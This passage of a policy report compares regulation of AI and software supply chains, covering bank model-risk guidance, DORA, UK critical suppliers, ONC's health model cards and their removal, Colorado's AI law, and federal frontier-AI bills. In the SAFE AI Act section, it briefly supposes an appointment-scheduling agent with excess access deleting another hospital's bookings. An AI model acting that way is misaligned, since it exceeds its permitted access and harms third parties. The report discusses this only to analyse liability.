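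The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks probably depend on outside developers more for these systems than for any other models. A bank that scores loans with a conventional statistical model has 12 pages of advice, but one that uses a language model to assess the same applications has only a footnote telling it to use its own risk management. The exclusion may be temporary, since the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

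It also defines model risk as the risk of adverse *financial* consequences. If a bank used the CV-screening tool, wrongly rejecting nurses or accountants would count as model risk only if it cost the bank money.

It is hard to say how well 15 years of this approach worked, because bank examinations are confidential. The best-known failure involved a model that JPMorgan Chase had built itself. In January 2012 one of its trading units adopted a new model that roughly halved the unit's reported risk. The bank later found that a spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, and that its reviewers had approved the model without enough testing. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year, though the model was only one of the causes. The reviewers could have seen every formula, so lack of access does not explain why their review failed. The guidance calls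 for "effective challenge" by experts with the independence and standing to get a model changed, and a software firm's testers would need the same standing to delay a launch.

### DORA's compulsory contract terms

The EU also holds the financial firm responsible, but gives it more help with its suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and others. It deals with all kinds of digital services, probably including models that banks rent over the internet.

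Every contract for such a service has to describe the service, say where the supplier will process data, and oblige the supplier to help when something goes wrong, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must also include:

- notice of any development that could materially affect the service
- rights for the bank to inspect and audit the supplier
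- the supplier's participation in certain security tests
- a transition period, so that the bank can move to another supplier.

For a bank that makes loan decisions with a rented model, the first of these terms should cover replacing the model with a new version. A supplementary EU regulation of 2025 deals with subcontractors that support critical functions, so the bank also has to consider the companies that its cloud host relies on.

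Under DORA, a bank can't legally use a supplier for a critical function without these terms, though a supplier isn't fined for refusing them. This strengthens the bank's negotiating position because, unlike a small software firm, it can truthfully say that it can't sign without the terms, and the supplier knows that every other EU bank will say the same. A similar rule might work for the makers of high-risk AI systems, though they spend far less on cloud services than banks do.

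Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms must arrange tests of systems that support critical functions at least once a year. The most important firms must also let testers attack their live systems, normally every three years. These tests cover resilience and security, so a loan model could pass them all and still wrongly reject applicants, a problem DORA leaves to other laws.

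### Supervising the supplier directly

If 60 banks rent from one host, each can check its own contract but can't see how the host's failure would affect the other 59. The EU and the UK have therefore given financial regulators powers over the suppliers themselves.

In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers under DORA. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was training general-purpose models. A lead overseer can demand documents from these suppliers, inspect their premises and recommend changes. If a supplier won't cooperate with an investigation, the overseer can charge it a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, the maximum is about €550,000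 a day, or about €100 million over six months.

The recommendations are not binding. If a supplier ignores one, national regulators can warn its customers and, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. Doing so would also harm the banks, so the threat is more credible against a supplier they could replace within a month, but a supplier that easy to replace would probably not be on the list.

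The UK's rules, in force since January 2025, require more of the supplier. A "critical third party" must test every year whether it could keep serving financial firms through a severe disruption, report serious incidents to regulators and the firms affected, and give its customers information from its tests. Few other rules anywhere make a supplier both test and tell its customers what it found. But the rules apply only to companies that the Treasury has designated. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any, so a year after the rules took effect there was no evidence about whether they work.

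### What American hospitals could read about predictive tools

Most American hospitals keep patient records in software from a handful of companies. That software often includes predictive tools, such as alerts that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review, partly because certain Medicare programmes require them.

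Under ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, a company that wanted certification had to give users enough information to judge any predictive tools it offered, though it did not have to offer any, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

From January 2025, the rules required a model card with 31 facts about each tool. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists some of these facts, including the developer, the source of funding, the intended use, uses outside the tool's scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users had to be able to read the facts in plain language on the screen or through a link. According to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the card also covered how the developer had validated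 the tool and how well it performed. American hospitals therefore got more information about validation and performance than EU law expressly gives firms that build on general-purpose models.

*SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, a paper on the law of social data in medicine, points out that health care providers still bore the burden of reading the card and deciding what it meant for their own patients.

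A study from before the rule shows why this duty is heavy. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, the largest maker of record software, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. It scored 0.63 on a common scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while the developer's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic overhauled the model the following year. A card would have contained the developer's own figures, so it wouldn't have revealed the gap, but a hospital could have compared its own results with those figures.

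In a 2023 survey that Paige Nong and colleagues analysed, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias.

### Why ONC removed the cards, and who objected

On 26 October 2026 ONC released another rule, HTI-5, which from 28 December ends the duty to supply the cards. It also ends developers' related duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but dropped 14 and revised seven. Apart from ending the AI card duty, the final rule was therefore much milder than the proposal.

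ONC first argued in its proposal that most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.

Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some replied that the cards were mainly for the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys, not for clinicians. This seems right. A nurse benefits when the person who bought the ward's heart monitors has read their safety tests, even though she doesn't read them herself.

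The California Department of Justice (2026) cites evidence that hospitals want such information. In 2022 it began asking hospitals how they dealt with bias in the tools they bought. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and they said important details were hidden behind "proprietary walls". The department also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents called transparency important.

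Neither side has strong evidence about the cards' readers. Developers had been supplying the cards for less than a year when ONC proposed to abolish them, so the lack of published research on their use means little. The survey's respondents belonged to a body that promotes trustworthy AI, and calling transparency important takes no effort. The coalition introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand because it took some work.

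ONC's second argument, that the rule treated competitors unfairly, is harder to answer. Developers of certified software had to write cards, while technology companies selling similar tools outside the scheme did not. The California department called relaxing the rule for everyone on this ground a "lowest common denominator" theory, and said that ONC's standards influence the whole industry. But ONC can't require companies to certify their software, though Congress could apply the duty to all of them.

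ONC also argued that the cards were a burden that discouraged investment. It estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule. In the rule's text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC expects lower barriers to attract more competitors and so give hospitals more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the changes without singling out the cards.

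Finally, ONC said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic replies that many tools in health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule covers them, but it binds the hospital. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and from 28 December the developer will have no matching federal duty to tell it. New York's law on hiring tools has the same flaw, since it puts a duty on the tool's user without a matching duty on the developer.

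If a developer now refuses to answer, the hospital can rely only on its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends that the purchase agreement require the 31 facts, with new ones after each update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital will get whatever the developer gives everyone. For existing tools, that information may be quite good, because the developer has already written the cards and gains little by withdrawing them.

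Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, is an example of a powerful customer learning from its own checks on the companies it uses. In a pilot across six states, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that the government sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these approvals are to be expected, since the AI may have passed every doubtful case to the clinicians. But the companies earn part of their pay from savings on denied treatments, and without these records the public could not have known how many approvals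 depended on the clinicians.

### What UK regulators did with the 2023 principle

In its white paper, the UK government told regulators that they may require companies to test or carry out due diligence. The regulators then mostly explained how their existing powers applied to AI. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the competition authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO), the communications regulator (Ofcom) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

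The DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025) is its member regulators' joint statement on checking AI systems, including checks by outside firms. It says firms "may wish to" commission such checks to show they comply with the law. This wording is weaker than the white paper's. The statement created no new duty, and the UK still seems to have no general law that requires a company to test an AI system or tell the next company in the supply chain what it found. The government's code on AI cyber security asks for both but is voluntary.

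Some older laws impose binding duties, and one of them, data protection law, suits supply chains rather well. If a hospital uses the CV tool, the hospital is normally the "controller" of the applicants' data, the software firm is its "processor" and the cloud host is a sub-processor. The hospital may use only a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. The firm must give the hospital the information needed to show compliance, and must allow audits. It must also put the same obligations into its contract with the host, and it remains liable to the hospital if the host fails to meet them. This is the "back-to-back" contract that Schnurr wants for AI, and British and European companies have been signing such terms since 2018.

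The chain ends with the last company that handles the applicants' data. A model developer that licensed its model to the host and never sees a CV is outside the chain. How the developer trained the model on nursing diplomas is also outside it, unless the training data included personal data. In that case, the ICO can use its powers over the developer directly, but the hospital gets no right to ask about the training.

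The ICO also ran voluntary audits of companies that develop or provide hiring tools, and found "considerable areas for improvement". In its November 2024 report, it made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. Some tools had guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. These companies had agreed to be audited, so the rest of the market may well be worse. The audits are some of the best evidence that a regulator with technical staff can find faults in these tools that employers miss.

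The other three regulators place the main duty on the company that deals directly with the public. The FCA says that "the onus is ultimately on the firm". The Bank of England's supervisors are more specific. Since May 2024 they have expected larger banks to validate their own use of vendors' models, and unlike the American agencies, they did not exclude generative AI. Ofcom requires online services to assess the risk of illegal content, including how their algorithms contribute to its spread, and recommends that they consider outside assessments.

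The CMA goes further up the chain, saying consumer law is relevant to businesses that develop AI for other businesses to use with consumers, as well as to the businesses that deal with those consumers. Both must show "professional diligence", and the maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover. A shop whose chatbot invents a discount can't avoid liability because another company built the chatbot, and the builder may be liable too. This law does little for the rejected nurse, because she is not a consumer of the CV tool.

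The UK's approach spared companies a new set of rules while the technology was changing quickly. But it also makes a supplier's duties depend on whose data it handles and whom its customers serve. A model developer that supplies a bank, a shop and the maker of a hiring tool can face three different sets of expectations.

### Colorado's law before and after May 2026

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which required developers to supply documentation to the companies that use their systems. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, and it never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the replacement. The table draws on that note, on Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*,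 and on a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make important decisions about people or are a "substantial factor" in them | Those that "materially influence" such decisions |
| What the developer tells the deployer | Foreseeable and harmful uses, summaries of training data, known discrimination risks, limitations | Information on intended uses, limitations and risk mitigation |
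| What the developer tells the state | Known discrimination risks, within 90 days of finding them | No equivalent duty |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Required | Not required |
| Liability | Joint and several | By share of fault; the developer answers only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to |

Neither law applies these duties to medical devices that the FDA regulates, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

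An employer using a CV tool loses the most useful items on the old list. A summary of the training data could have shown that the data included few foreign diplomas, and the employer needs to be told of any known discrimination risks. Developers had a reason to dislike the duty to disclose those risks, because a written list of them would be the first document an applicant's lawyer requested.

The change in liability matters as much. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the software firm 70% at fault and the employer 30%, but the firm has only $20,000 left. Under joint and several liability, the employer must cover what the firm can't pay, so it pays $80,000 and the applicant receives the full award. Under liability by share of fault, the employer pays only $30,000 and the firm pays $20,000, so the applicant does not receive the remaining $50,000.

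The new rule is fairer to the employer, which did less wrong. But joint liability gives an employer a strong reason to ask whether its supplier is careful and has insurance. With separate shares, the risk that the supplier can't pay falls on the applicant, who didn't choose the supplier and can't check it. The limit on developers' liability resembles the opt-out in the EU's Article 25. A developer that doesn't market its model for hiring, and never agrees to that use, could have a good defence even if it knows customers build hiring tools on the model.

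Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI has sued. LawFuel explains that a court order bars the state from enforcing either the original law or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI doesn't have to make until the state has finished its rules. A firm that waits for that ruling before writing its documentation could have only those 14 days to do it.

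### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that arranges tests of the most advanced models and can block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What happens before release |
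|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, even for internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

A developer that refused to let its model be tested could be barred from releasing it, a much stronger sanction than a bank or hospital could threaten. The three proposals differ mainly in how far they trust private testers. If a developer chooses and pays its own tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators avoid that problem, but they need to be as skilled as the developer's staff, and the developer can pay far more than the government.

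The maker of the CV tool would benefit indirectly, because the tests concern the dangers of the most advanced models. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, also included model cards and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those could help a firm choose a model, depending on how much the public versions contained.

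Only the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would clearly change the legal position between companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a software firm builds an agent to manage one hospital's appointments and gives it more access than it needs, and the agent deletes another hospital's bookings. That hospital could claim from the model developer, which is easy to find and can afford to pay.

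That would give developers a much better reason to make agents cautious. But the software firm could have prevented the loss cheaply by limiting the agent's access, so the rule would work best if the firm stayed liable for its own carelessness. The rule might also not cover the CV tool, because a low score for a good nurse is a bad answer to a request, and it is doubtful that this counts as an "action" against her.

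Hashim and colleagues see timing as the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has told developers of frontier models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so outside testing may become normal for these companies before Congress votes on any of the bills.

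### Who carries the main burden

| Regime | Main burden | Who must test | Who must disclose | If a supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Bank | Bank (not enforceable) | Nobody | The bank tests from outside, limits use or buys elsewhere |
| DORA contracts | Financial firm | Financial firm, with the supplier's help | Supplier, through the contract | The firm can't use it for critical functions |
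| DORA, critical suppliers | Shared by firm and supplier | As above | Supplier, to the overseer | Daily penalties; banks may have to leave |
| UK, critical suppliers | Supplier, once designated | Supplier | Supplier, to regulators and customers | Regulators can act against it directly |
| US health, HTI-1 | Maker of record software | Maker, as part of managing risks | Maker, to users | It risks its certification |
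| US health from 28 December 2026 | Hospital | Nobody under the certification rules | Nobody, unless a contract says so | The hospital bargains or does without |
| UK data protection law | Controller, such as an employer | Controller assesses high-risk uses of data | Processor, to the controller | The controller may not use it |
| Colorado from 2027 | Split between developer and deployer | Nobody | Developer to deployer; deployer to the people affected | The state can enforce, once the court allows it |
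| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Model developer | Government | Developer, to the evaluators | The government can block the model |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts (bills) | Model developer | Independent organisations | Developer, to those organisations | The government can block the model |
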